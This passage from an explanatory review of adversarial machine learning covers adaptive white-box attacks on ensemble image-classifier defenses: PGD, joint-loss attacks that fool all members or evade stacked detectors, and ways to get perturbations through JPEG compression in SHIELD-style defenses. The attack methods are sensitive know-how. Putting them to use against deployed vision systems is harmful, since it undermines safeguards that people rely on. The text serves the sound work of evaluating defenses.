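# Adaptive white-box attacks on ensemble defenses, and whether less correlated members resist them

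## Ensemble defenses and attackers who know them

An ensemble defense is meant to protect a machine-learning classifier, in most of the research an image classifier, against inputs that an attacker has altered to fool it. The defender runs each input through several models, called members, and combines their outputs into one answer. Defenders hope that a small alteration which misleads one member will leave enough of the others unaffected. Most of these defenses date from 2017 to 2024 and differ mainly in how they make their members unlike one another. SHIELD, from 2018, used four networks trained on photographs of different JPEG quality. Later designs varied the training objective, the architecture or the numerical precision. The hardest test for any of these defenses is an attacker who knows every member and the rule that combines them, and who looks for one alteration that fools the whole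 ensemble.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Given an input x that a classifier f correctly labels y, an adversarial example is a second input x′, close to x, that f gets wrong. The perturbation budget ε sets how close x′ must be. It is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. In the ℓ∞ norm, the size of a change is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value in an 8-bit image up or down by as many as 8 steps at once. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a big change to a few pixels can have the same ℓ2 size as a small change to many.

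Neither the ℓ∞ norm nor the ℓ2 norm matches human sight very well. In *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019) show attacked photographs of a koala and an alp, each with an ℓ∞ change of 16/255. The change is plainly visible on the alp but not on the koala, even though the alp's change is smaller in ℓ2. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that norm-bounded attacks are a poor match for real threats. They defend the setting as a minimum test, because a system that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

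In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that a linear model is enough to explain why such small changes matter. Suppose the model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights have average size m. An attacker who shifts every input value by ε, each in the direction of its weight's sign, moves the total by ε·m·n. With the budget fixed at ε, the effect grows with n, and a color image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear to be vulnerable in the same way. In their best-known illustration, a change the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image altered the label that the network GoogLeNet gave to a photograph.

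An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a wrong label the attacker chose in advance. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, point out that people who propose attacks tend to report targeted results, because targeted attacks are harder to carry out, and people who propose defenses tend to report untargeted results, because untargeted attacks are harder to defend against. Targeted attacks are also preferable on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with many near-identical classes, because mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman hardly counts as a failure.

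### Projected gradient descent

The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard for both attacking and training networks. It needs a loss L, a number that rises as the model's output moves away from the true label. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights. PGD leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the image:

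xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(xₜ, y) ) )

Here α is the step size, ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and Proj pulls the result back inside the budget. For example, a pixel value might be 120 in the original image, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. The attack starts at a random point within the budget, say 127 for this pixel value. It computes the gradient for every pixel value and keeps only the signs. A plus sign at this pixel means that a higher value raises the loss, so the attack raises the value to 129. The budget allows a maximum of 128, so the projection lowers the value to 128. Every other pixel value has changed in the same step, so the attack computes a new gradient at the new image and repeats the process, often for dozens or hundreds of rounds.

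For an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the perturbation if it exceeds the budget. A targeted attack computes the loss for the label the attacker wants and subtracts the step instead of adding it. The older fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step of size ε, so it is faster but much weaker.

PGD can stop at a local maximum, a point where no small step helps although a better perturbation exists elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were nearly equal every time, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. Their evidence came from single networks on two small-image datasets, and it does not carry over to a defense that makes gradients unreliable.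 *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

### How an ensemble reaches one answer

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. One common way to combine an ensemble's members is to average their logits or probabilities and choose the class with the highest average. Another is a majority vote, in which each member casts one equal vote for its top class, whatever its scores. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (Jonas and Evans, 2020) defines both methods, along with a stricter unanimity rule. In its version of majority voting, a class needs votes from more than half the members, and the system rejects the input if no class gets them. Under unanimity, the system rejects the input if any members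 disagree.

The choice of rule changes what the attacker has to do. Suppose two members give "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%, while a third, fooled by the attack, gives "dog" 95% and "cat" 5%. A majority vote picks "cat", two to one, but averaging the probabilities picks "dog", 58% to 42%. Under averaging, one confidently wrong member can outweigh the others, and averaging logits makes this easier because logits have no upper limit.

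The average of several networks is itself one larger network with its own gradient, so PGD runs on it unchanged. With a vote, a tiny change to the image almost never changes any member's top class, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD can't use it. Cornelius and colleagues faced this problem when they attacked SHIELD, which uses a vote. They averaged the members' logits during the search and found that this worked well enough. Both approaches are joint attacks, which use information from all the available members to search for one perturbation that fools the ensemble as a whole.

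### Low transfer and joint robustness

The case for ensembles is that an attack on one model does not always work on, or "transfer" to, another. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) illustrates this argument: each member has its own region of harmful perturbations, an attacker must find a perturbation where several regions overlap, and training can shrink the overlap.

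This argument conflates the claim that a perturbation made for member A usually fails on member B with the claim that no perturbation within the budget fools both at once. The second claim is much stronger because it covers every perturbation the budget allows, not just those that an attack on A happens to find.

An artificial case shows that an attacker can fool every member of an ensemble at once even when perturbations don't transfer between members. Suppose one member receives only the left half of a picture and another only the right half. A perturbation made for the first changes nothing on the right, so it has no effect on the second. But the attacker can perturb the left half against one member and the right half against the other in the same picture. The ℓ∞ norm limits each pixel separately, so the combined perturbation stays within the same limit as each half alone. The ℓ2 norm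 increases modestly, since two perturbations of equal length on separate pixels have a combined length √2 times that of one, and n of them have a combined length √n times that of one.

The usual way of reporting transfer cannot show this. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) reports a grid in which cell (i, j) gives the result of testing member j on perturbations made for member i. The diagonal holds direct attacks and the other cells hold transferred ones, so no cell covers a perturbation made against both members at once.

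Bui, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness*, measured the transfer of perturbations between members separately from each member's own robustness. They attacked two-member averaging ensembles on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, using PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. With the 2019 diversity method, each member's accuracy was about 30 percentage points higher on perturbations made for its partner than on those made for itself. In Bui and colleagues' own ensemble the gap was only about 17 points, so perturbations transferred more readily. Yet their ensemble classified 45.5% of attacked images correctly, against 42.9% for the diversity-trained one. Its members were individually more robust, with about 41% accuracy under direct attack compared with 31% and 33%. In the diversity-trained ensemble, 7.6%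 of all images fooled the average but only one of the two members, as in the earlier example of the overconfident "dog".

Bui and colleagues' comparison shows that a lower transfer rate need not mean a more robust ensemble. They also concluded that an ensemble cannot withstand white-box attacks unless its members withstand direct ones, but a comparison of a few ensembles cannot support that claim. Under a unanimity rule, every member could in principle be weak as long as no two were weak in the same places, and Jonas and Evans say that an ensemble's strength depends on this separation.

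There are also reasons to doubt that accurate models can avoid sharing weaknesses. Goodfellow and colleagues reported in 2014 that averaging models gave no significant protection. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) proves that, under a particular mathematical model of the data, two classifiers with almost no errors must share adversarial perturbations. Real photographs may not fit that model closely.

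### What the attacker knows

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) sorts attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including any defenses. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond the system's outputs to queries. A gray-box attacker is anywhere in between, and for an ensemble often has the weights of only some members.

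Low transfer helps in the gray-box and black-box settings. An attacker who lacks a member's weights must build the perturbation on the members they have, or on a substitute model, and rely on it transferring. An attacker with all the weights doesn't depend on transfer, so only joint robustness can stop the attack. Researchers still require the white-box test, partly because of Kerckhoffs' principle, a security rule that a system should stay safe even when everything about its design is public. A defense may keep small secrets, such as cryptographic keys, but only if the defender can replace them easily and an attacker cannot work them out from the outputs.

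Knowing a system's weights is also different from taking its defense into account. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, call attackers static if they use existing methods without regard to the defense, and adaptive if they design the attack around it. According to Tramèr and colleagues, adaptive testing was rare in 2017 but nearly universal among new defenses by 2020. Yet when they attacked thirteen recent defenses, almost all of which had come with adaptive tests, they reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below the reported figure. The original tests had often reused an attack that broke some earlier defense, without fitting it to the new one.

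### Robust accuracy and why it is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of attacked inputs that the system still classifies correctly. Targeted success rate is the share that receive the wrong label the attacker chose. The two need not add up to 100%, because an attack can miss its target label and still cause a misclassification. In the white-box attack on SHIELD by Cornelius and colleagues, 64.3% of images received the chosen label and 1.7% kept the right one, which leaves 34% with some other wrong label. A reader who saw only the targeted success rate might wrongly conclude that about a third of the images were still classified correctly.

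An input is robust if no perturbation within the budget makes the model misclassify it. An attack tries only some of these perturbations, so it may miss one that a better attack would find. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and the weaker the attack, the larger the overestimate can be. Only a mathematical proof can give a lower bound.

A weaker attack can greatly overstate an ensemble's robustness. Bui and colleagues measured 48.6% robust accuracy for a three-member version of their ensemble against 250 steps of PGD. Under AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that counts an input as lost if any one succeeds, accuracy was 20.8% at the same budget on a sample of 1,000 images. The ensemble's lead over a single adversarially trained network also shrank, from about 7 points to under 5. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse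 parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack and tested it on more than 50 models from 35 published defenses. In almost every case, robust accuracy was lower than in the original evaluation.

Gradient masking often inflates robustness figures. A defense that masks gradients makes them useless to the attacker, so PGD fails to find adversarial inputs that still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and the other in part. Where a processing step had no usable gradient, they ran the real step on the forward pass and used a smooth approximation of it on the backward pass. Where the defense added randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

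Gradient masking leaves signs that a tester can check for. A one-step attack should not beat PGD, and a black-box attack should not beat a white-box one. Random guessing should not find adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. With an unlimited perturbation budget, any attack should reach 100% success. These checks matter more for ensembles than for most defenses, since voting, image compression and random preprocessing all interfere with gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) plots the loss of a recent ensemble around an input and finds a surface so full of spikes that plain gradient descent had little chance of working. Holding the defense's random choices constant made the surface much smoother, though a significant local minimum remained.

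## One perturbation against several members: the 2017 combined defenses

By 2017 researchers had broken most of the published defenses against adversarial examples, and an obvious next step was to combine several weak ones. He et al. attacked three such combinations with full knowledge of each. The first two combined members chosen to cover each other's weaknesses. He et al. built the third themselves from three unrelated detectors.

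They did not fix a perturbation budget. Instead they looked for the smallest perturbation that worked, using a search that Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, had already turned on ten detection methods. It minimizes

‖x′ − x‖² + c · J(F(x′), y)

The first term is the squared ℓ2 size of the perturbation. J is a penalty that shrinks as the output of the network F gets closer to the answer the attacker wants, and the constant c sets its weight. He and colleagues drew 100 test images at random from MNIST, a set of small grayscale handwritten digits, and 100 from CIFAR-10, and kept those that the network classified correctly. Nearly every attack succeeded, so the useful measure of a defense is the average ℓ2 distortion, which is larger for better defenses and is computed with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

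### Feature squeezing

Feature squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi proposed in *Feature Squeezing* (2017), runs one network on three versions of an image: the original, a copy with fewer color levels, and a copy smoothed by a median filter. Reducing the color levels should erase small changes to many pixels, and smoothing should erase large changes to a few. The defense flags the image as adversarial if any two of the three sets of class probabilities differ by more than a threshold. Against attackers who ignored the defense, it distinguished adversarial images from clean ones with 99.74% accuracy. *Feature Squeezing* left adaptive attackers to future work.

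Warren He and colleagues first attacked each kind of squeezing separately. Rounding colors gives the attacker no gradient, so they searched for a perturbation using the network without rounding, and checked after each update whether the rounded image also fooled the network. They repeated the search from several random starting points and kept the smallest perturbation that succeeded. For the combined defense, they gave equal weight to gradients from the original and smoothed versions, and used the rounded version only to check whether the image would stay below the detection threshold.

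| Average ℓ2 distortion | No defense | Fewer colors only | Smoothing only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 1.57 | 4.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.205 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, fooling the combination took 23% more distortion than fooling color reduction alone. MNIST suits this defense because its digits are nearly black and white, so squeezing barely changes a clean digit. On CIFAR-10, the combination appeared weaker than color reduction alone. That can hardly be true, since an image that passes the combined check almost always fools the color-reduced copy as well. More likely, the search against color reduction alone missed smaller perturbations that the combined search found. All these distortions are upper bounds on the smallest one that would work. The attacked CIFAR-10 images also passed the check more comfortably than the clean ones, with an average disagreement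 score of 0.168 against 0.225.

### A joint loss against 21 networks

The second defense, by Abbasi and Gagné, uses separate networks as members. For each of the ten MNIST digits, they noted which other digits a simple attack most often turned it into, then trained one specialist on only those digits and another on all the remaining digits. With a generalist trained on all ten, this makes 21 networks. If the generalist and every specialist able to output some digit agree on it, that digit is the answer. Otherwise all 21 vote, and a low share of votes for the winner marks the input as suspicious. Abbasi and Gagné expected that an attacker could not fool the generalist and all the relevant specialists at once.

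He and colleagues chose a random target digit t for each image and tried to make every network that could output t do so. They changed only the penalty term:

‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σⱼ J(Fⱼ(x′), t), summed over all members j that can output t

The sum leaves out specialists that were not trained on t, because no perturbation could make them output it. Each digit belongs to exactly one specialist in each of the ten pairs, so the sum has 11 terms, ten for specialists and one for the generalist.

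The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so each step moves the image in the direction that helps most across all 11 networks. In Carlini and Wagner's form of the penalty, J stops falling once the target class leads the other classes by a set amount. A network already fooled by that amount adds nothing to the gradient, so the search concentrates on the rest. Other researchers had also computed perturbations on several models at once, but for a different purpose. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), untargeted perturbations transferred between models much better than targeted ones, and attacking a group of models together was a way to make targeted ones transfer.

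The joint attack succeeded on every image. All 11 networks gave the target digit, so the defense had the highest possible confidence in the wrong answer. The average distortion was 2.50, which He and colleagues report is 81.2% more than the attack needed to fool a single MNIST classifier.

This percentage probably overstates what the ensemble added. It is calculated from the 1.38 baseline in the color-reduction experiments, which appear to have used untargeted attacks, while the attack on the specialists was targeted and so harder even without a defense. Carlini and Wagner's targeted attacks on an unprotected MNIST network needed an average distortion of 2.05. Compared with that figure, the specialists added about 22%, although the two studies used different networks. He et al. did not attack the CIFAR-10 version because its accuracy was already low on clean images.

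### Three detectors folded into one classifier

The third combination leaves the classifier unchanged and adds three detectors, any of which can reject an image. Gong and colleagues' detector is a second network trained to tell clean images from adversarial ones. Metzen and colleagues' detector is trained for the same task but takes the classifier's internal activations as input. Feinman and colleagues' detector estimates how typical an image's last-layer activations are for its predicted class and flags the image if they are atypical.

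An attacker now has to do two things at once, namely produce a wrong label and keep every detector quiet. He and colleagues turned this into an ordinary attack on one classifier, with a construction that Carlini and Wagner had used against single detectors. Suppose the classifier F has N classes with logits F(x)ᵢ, and each detector j gives a score Dⱼ(x) that is positive when it flags the image. Let D(x) be the largest of the three scores. The new classifier G has one extra class that stands for "adversarial":

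G(x)ᵢ = F(x)ᵢ for i = 1, …, N

G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (D(x) + 1) · maxᵢ F(x)ᵢ, the score of the extra class

If the top logit is 10 and the highest detector score is 0.2, the extra class scores 12 and wins. If the highest detector score is −0.3, the extra class scores 7 and loses to the ordinary label. Any image that G assigns to an ordinary class has therefore passed all three detectors, and the attacker can run the usual search on G. Because D is a maximum, its gradient comes from the detector with the highest score, so the attack targets that detector at each step.

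Carlini and Wagner built G to be mostly linear, because the search uses a single constant c to weigh distortion against success. If the penalty varied by several orders of magnitude, no single value of c would suit the whole search, and the defense would look stronger than it was.

The three detectors together raised the average distortion on CIFAR-10 from 0.11 to 0.18, an increase that He and colleagues give as 60%. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a perturbation of 0.18 changes each by less than one of the 256 brightness levels on average. Carlini and Wagner had found that Metzen's detector alone raised the distortion by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, and that Gong's raised it by less than 5%. The combination therefore raised the distortion by a somewhat larger percentage than its best member did, but by about the same absolute amount, 0.07 against 0.06.

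To find out why combining the detectors helped so little, He and colleagues made perturbations that evaded one detector and tried them on the other two.

| Perturbation made to evade | Evades Gong | Evades Metzen | Evades Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Perturbations made for Gong's or Metzen's detector nearly always evaded Feinman's, but those made for Feinman's evaded the other two only about a fifth of the time. Similarity between detectors would affect transfer equally in both directions, so the difference probably reflects how weak Feinman's detector was on this dataset. Carlini and Wagner found that the detector scored 80% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images as more typical than the originals. An attacker could therefore usually evade it without trying, which left the union of three detectors with in effect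 only two.

He et al. took the table as evidence that transfer helps the attacker. It may, but about half of the perturbations made for Gong's or Metzen's detector failed on the other, and the joint attack still evaded all three. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) also warns that a low transfer rate may reflect a poor match between the source and target models rather than a robust target.

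### How much correlation matters in a linear model

A simple calculation shows roughly how much protection dissimilar members can offer, though it rests on strong assumptions and does not describe any real ensemble.

Suppose there are two classes and K members. Each member's margin is its score for the true label minus its score for the wrong one, and the attack fools the member when its margin reaches zero. At the original image every margin equals m. Member k's margin is linear in the image, with a gradient gₖ of length 1, so a perturbation δ changes it to m + gₖ·δ. The cosine of the angle between any two gradients is ρ, the members' gradient correlation, which is 1 when the gradients are parallel, 0 when perpendicular and −1 when opposite.

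To fool every member, the attacker needs gₖ·δ ≤ −m for all K of them. Let S be the sum of the K gradients. Its squared length is K(1 + (K−1)ρ), because it contains K products of a gradient with itself and K(K−1) products of two different gradients. Adding up the K conditions gives S·δ ≤ −Km. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so

‖δ‖ ≥ Km / ‖S‖ = m √( K / (1 + (K−1)ρ) )

A perturbation of this length pointed directly against S lowers every margin to exactly zero, so the bound is also the answer.

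An attacker who attacks only one member and relies on transfer does much worse. Moving a distance d against one member's gradient lowers another's margin by only dρ, so the perturbation must have length m/ρ to fool the second member.

| Gradient correlation ρ | Attack on one member that also fools another | Joint attack, 2 members | Joint attack, 4 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | m | m | m |
| 0.5 | 2m | 1.15m | 1.26m |
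| 0.1 | 10m | 1.35m | 1.75m |
| 0 | impossible | 1.41m | 2m |

As the correlation falls to zero, transfer goes from automatic to impossible, while the joint attack on four members only doubles in size.

Adding members does not help much either, unless the correlation is close to zero. At ρ = 0.5, the required perturbation never exceeds 1.41m, because the formula levels off at m/√ρ as members are added. At ρ = 0 it grows as √K, so a tenfold increase takes 100 members. For the 11 networks that He and colleagues attacked together, perpendicular gradients and equal margins would have increased the required perturbation by a factor of 3.3. They reported a factor of 1.8, or about 1.2 relative to the targeted baseline.

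#### Votes and opposing gradients

The combining rule changes the result slightly. An averaging ensemble fails when the mean margin reaches zero, which is equivalent to the summed condition above, so the threshold is the same. Under a majority vote, fooling three of the four members is enough, which takes a perturbation of size 1.73m instead of 2m at ρ = 0, and 1.22m instead of 1.26m at ρ = 0.5. With more than two classes, the number of members the attacker must fool is harder to determine, because fooled members may vote for different wrong labels.

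Negative correlation looks much more promising. With four members at ρ = −0.2, the attacker needs a perturbation of 3.16m. At ρ = −1/(K−1), the lowest correlation that all pairs of K gradients can share, the gradients cancel out and no perturbation works. Adam and Speciel (2020), in *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, point out that these gradients form a regular simplex, with three spaced 120 degrees apart or four pointing to the corners of a tetrahedron. This minimum approaches zero as K grows, so in a large ensemble even the best arrangement is nearly perpendicular.

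Accurate linear members cannot reach that limit. If their gradients cancelled, their margins would total Km for every input. But on a clean image of the other class, every accurate member has a negative margin for the first label, so the total is negative. This argument does not apply to neural networks, because their gradients vary with the input. The gradients could cancel at one image and align a short distance away, which would be a form of gradient masking.

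#### What gradient correlation leaves out

Adam and Speciel proposed a different measure, the share of all directions in which every member loses confidence. It is one half for a single model and 1/2ᴷ for K perpendicular gradients, or 1/16 for four members. This is the chance that a randomly chosen direction works against every member. An attacker who knows the gradients can choose the best direction instead, and in the linear model needs a perturbation only twice as large for four members as for one. Adam and Speciel warn that their measure doesn't account for how strong each member is. Three copies of one well-hardened network score badly on it but could still be more robust than three different ordinary networks.

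They also expect separately trained networks to have roughly perpendicular gradients from the start. If so, pushing the correlation toward zero would gain little. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019) reports results that fit this. In pairs of small MNIST networks, perturbations transferred about 70% of the time when the networks were trained to have parallel gradients, 4% with no constraint and 2% when they were trained to have perpendicular gradients. Later defenses used members trained for low gradient correlation, and the joint attack is the real test of these defenses.

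The calculation also assumes gradients of equal length, and in practice length can matter more than angle. A member with a gradient twice as long can be fooled with half the perturbation. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) trained MNIST networks to have gradients of different sizes, eight networks for each size, and the attack succeeded more often as the gradients grew. If a method makes gradients both less correlated and shorter, diversity could therefore be wrongly credited for robustness that came from the shorter gradients.

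The formula holds only for ℓ2. Under an ℓ∞ budget, perpendicular gradients don't determine how much harder it is to fool two members than one. For example, if two members with two input pixels have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), each uses only one pixel, and fooling both needs no larger a change to any pixel than fooling one. If the weights are (1, 1) and (1, −1), the largest change to any pixel must be twice as big to fool both. The gradient correlation is zero in both cases. Most tests of ensemble defenses use ℓ∞ budgets, so a reported cosine is at best a rough guide to their results.

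Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, prove a related result about transfer. They study sets of models that fit the same data almost equally well. If an attacker perturbs each input by an ℓ2 distance η against the best-fitting linear model ŵ, the margin of another linear model with weights w falls by η‖w‖cos(w, ŵ). Under an exponential loss and with weights of length 1, the attack multiplies the loss of w by e^(η·cos(w, ŵ)). With η = 1, that factor is 2.7 for an identical model, 1.6 at a cosine of 0.5, and 1 (no damage) for perpendicular weights.

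The theorem supports switching to a different model after an attack on the first, the use Hsu and colleagues intend. It does not cover an attacker who targets both models together, and Hsu and colleagues say that no single measure of diversity guarantees robustness against all adaptive attacks. A linear model's weights are also its gradient, so its weight correlation and gradient correlation with another linear model are equal. In deep networks the two correlations can differ widely, which matters for SHIELD because its reported similarity is between weights.

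### Why separately trained models share weaknesses

Perturbations often transfer between separately trained networks, which would never happen if the networks were linear and had perpendicular gradients. Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training set in half and trained one network on each half. Perturbations made for the first fooled the second 98% of the time, at an average distortion of 5.1, far more than the 2.05 needed to fool a network directly. This fits the linear model, where an attacker can still get transfer when the gradients have a small positive correlation by pushing well past the first member's boundary.

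In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how much the sets of perturbations that fool two models overlap. For each MNIST digit, they looked for as many mutually perpendicular perturbations as possible that fooled the same network, each with an ℓ2 size of up to 5. By the same geometry as in the calculation above, a linear model whose boundary lies at distance m has about (ε/m)² such directions within a budget of ε, so a budget of 2m gives four.

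For two fully connected networks, an average of 44 directions fooled the first, and 25 of these also fooled the second. Random perturbations of size 5 from the region spanned by the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. For two convolutional networks, about 15 directions fooled the first and only 2 of these also fooled the second, but random perturbations from their region still fooled the second network 63% of the time. A perturbation size of 5 is large for MNIST, and a smaller limit would leave fewer shared directions.

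They also measured the distance between the models' decision boundaries. An image moved in an adversarial direction crossed the first network's boundary after an average distance of 1.64, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 from that point. The gap was 0.63 when the second network had been adversarially trained, meaning trained on attacked images. An attacker who goes slightly past the first boundary will therefore usually cross the second.

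Part of this comes from the training data. Tramèr and colleagues tested models that distinguish 3s from 7s by perturbing every image along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, which requires no information about any model. At an ℓ2 size of 4, accuracy fell from 98% to 39% for a linear model, from 99% to 43% for a fully connected network and from nearly 100% to 76% for a convolutional one. Any model that learns the task from these images is likely to rely partly on that direction, and so to be vulnerable along it.

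*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on how networks represent features. A network usually has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the directions representing different features overlap, and activating one feature partly activates others. An attacker can exploit these overlaps by activating features in combinations that never occur in real data. Which features overlap depends on which ones tend to occur together in the training data, so models trained on similar data have similar overlaps.

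Stevinson and colleagues tested this on small artificial networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Perturbations transferred between networks 5% of the time when the input features were independent, 33% when they were correlated in pairs, and 98% when all of them were correlated. In image classifiers trained from different random starts, the patterns of overlap had correlations of 0.80 to 0.99. However, the transfer rates come from the artificial networks, and the researchers describe overlap as one sufficient cause of adversarial examples among several.

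The models seem to share similar responses to the input rather than similar internal coordinates. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) trained ten networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds. Perturbations of the images worked nearly as well on the other networks as on the one they were made for, but perturbations of a network's internal activations largely failed on the others. Two ensemble members can therefore have very different weights and internal layouts and still fail on the same altered image.

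Shared components, in addition to shared training data, help attacks transfer between models. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found strong transfer between smaller and larger versions of the same architecture, such as DenseNet121 and DenseNet201. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* found that network design mattered more for one attack, while pretraining and training data mattered more for another. Adversarial training can also make models more alike. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that two ordinary classifiers were sensitive to almost entirely different regions of an image, while the sensitive regions of adversarially trained classifiers overlapped consistently, even across architectures.

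Hsu and colleagues tested ten image classifiers that shared one pretrained network and differed in the small modules added to it. A PGD attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 cut the targeted model's accuracy from 97% to 44%, and the accuracy of the other nine fell to 62% on the same images. The other nine lost two-thirds as much accuracy as the targeted model, though Hsu and colleagues describe this as poor transfer.

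However, models do not have to share weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues added a mark to the two center pixels of their images of 3s and 7s. The two values had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. A linear model cannot use this clue, but a quadratic model can predict the label from it perfectly. Before the change, perturbations transferred between the two models more than 60% of the time. Afterwards, an ordinary perturbation fooled only the linear model, and flipping the sign of the center pixels fooled only the quadratic one. An attacker could still fool both models by making both changes to the same image.

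Decision trees give the defender somewhat better results. Hsu and colleagues picked up to ten trees that disagreed with one another as much as possible, and searched exhaustively for perturbations that fooled all of them. As they added trees, the joint attack did less damage to each one, because fewer perturbations worked on them all. They tested this on samples of 100 data points from tables of financial, medical and criminal-justice records. Such trees split on a few yes-or-no features, so an attacker has far fewer ways to combine small changes than in an image with thousands of pixel values.

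## SHIELD: networks trained on different JPEG qualities, and the attack on all of them

SHIELD's four members share an architecture, a training set and starting weights, and differ only in the JPEG quality of their training images. *SHIELD* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) combined them with random compression of every incoming image, and the combination stopped most attacks by attackers who knew nothing about it. The later attack on all four members is one of the clearest tests of whether training members on different versions of the same data protects an ensemble.

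### What JPEG compression removes

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy proposed JPEG compression as a defense in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016). Most image classifiers are trained on JPEG photographs, and an adversarial perturbation usually turns a photograph into an image that JPEG would never produce, so they thought compressing it again might undo the perturbation's effect. It often did for small perturbations made with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) but failed for larger ones, and they concluded that JPEG alone could not guard against adversarial examples.

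A JPEG encoder first separates an image into one brightness channel and two color channels, and stores the color channels at lower resolution because people see fine detail mainly in brightness. It then splits each channel into blocks of 8×8 values. A discrete cosine transform rewrites each block as 64 coefficients, each of which measures how much of one wave pattern the block contains, from a flat tone (the lowest frequency) to a fine checkerboard (the highest). Most of the loss comes in the next step, quantization. The encoder divides each coefficient C by a step size Q and rounds the result to a whole number, and the decoder multiplies by Q again:

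C′ = Q · round(C / Q)

The quality setting determines the step sizes. The formula and table that Shin and Song, in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images* (2017), give for the brightness channel lead to these values at SHIELD's four qualities:

| JPEG quality | Step size, lowest frequency | Step size, highest frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 6.4 | 39.6 |
| 60 | 12.8 | 79.2 |
| 40 | 20 | 123.8 |
| 20 | 40 | 247.5 |

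At quality 80, JPEG divides a highest-frequency coefficient of 30 by 39.6 to get 0.76, which rounds to 1, so the decoder restores a coefficient of 39.6. At quality 60, it divides by 79.2 to get 0.38, which rounds to 0, and the detail disappears. A lowest-frequency coefficient of 30 survives at all four qualities. Adversarial perturbations tend to contain a lot of fine detail because ordinary attacks aren't designed to avoid it, so JPEG removes much of the perturbation.

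An attacker who expects compression can put the perturbation in frequencies that JPEG preserves. If the attacker may change each pixel value by up to ε, the lowest-frequency coefficient of a block can move by up to 8ε and the highest by about 6.6ε. A coefficient that starts at zero survives rounding if it reaches half a quantization step. With ε = 4, the attacker can move the lowest frequency by 32, which is more than the 20 needed even at quality 20. The highest frequency can move by about 26, which is enough at quality 80 but not at quality 60. Compression therefore removes some perturbations, but others survive at every quality. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), a method for altering personal photographs so that deepfake generators cannot learn from them, also shifts its perturbations into the low and middle frequencies that survive compression.

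### Why Das and colleagues expected the members to disagree

Heavy compression also damages clean images, and a network trained only on sharp photographs is more likely to misclassify the damaged ones. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017), in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, therefore retrained networks on compressed images, which they called vaccination. They made nine of these networks, for JPEG qualities from 100 down to 20, on CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs.

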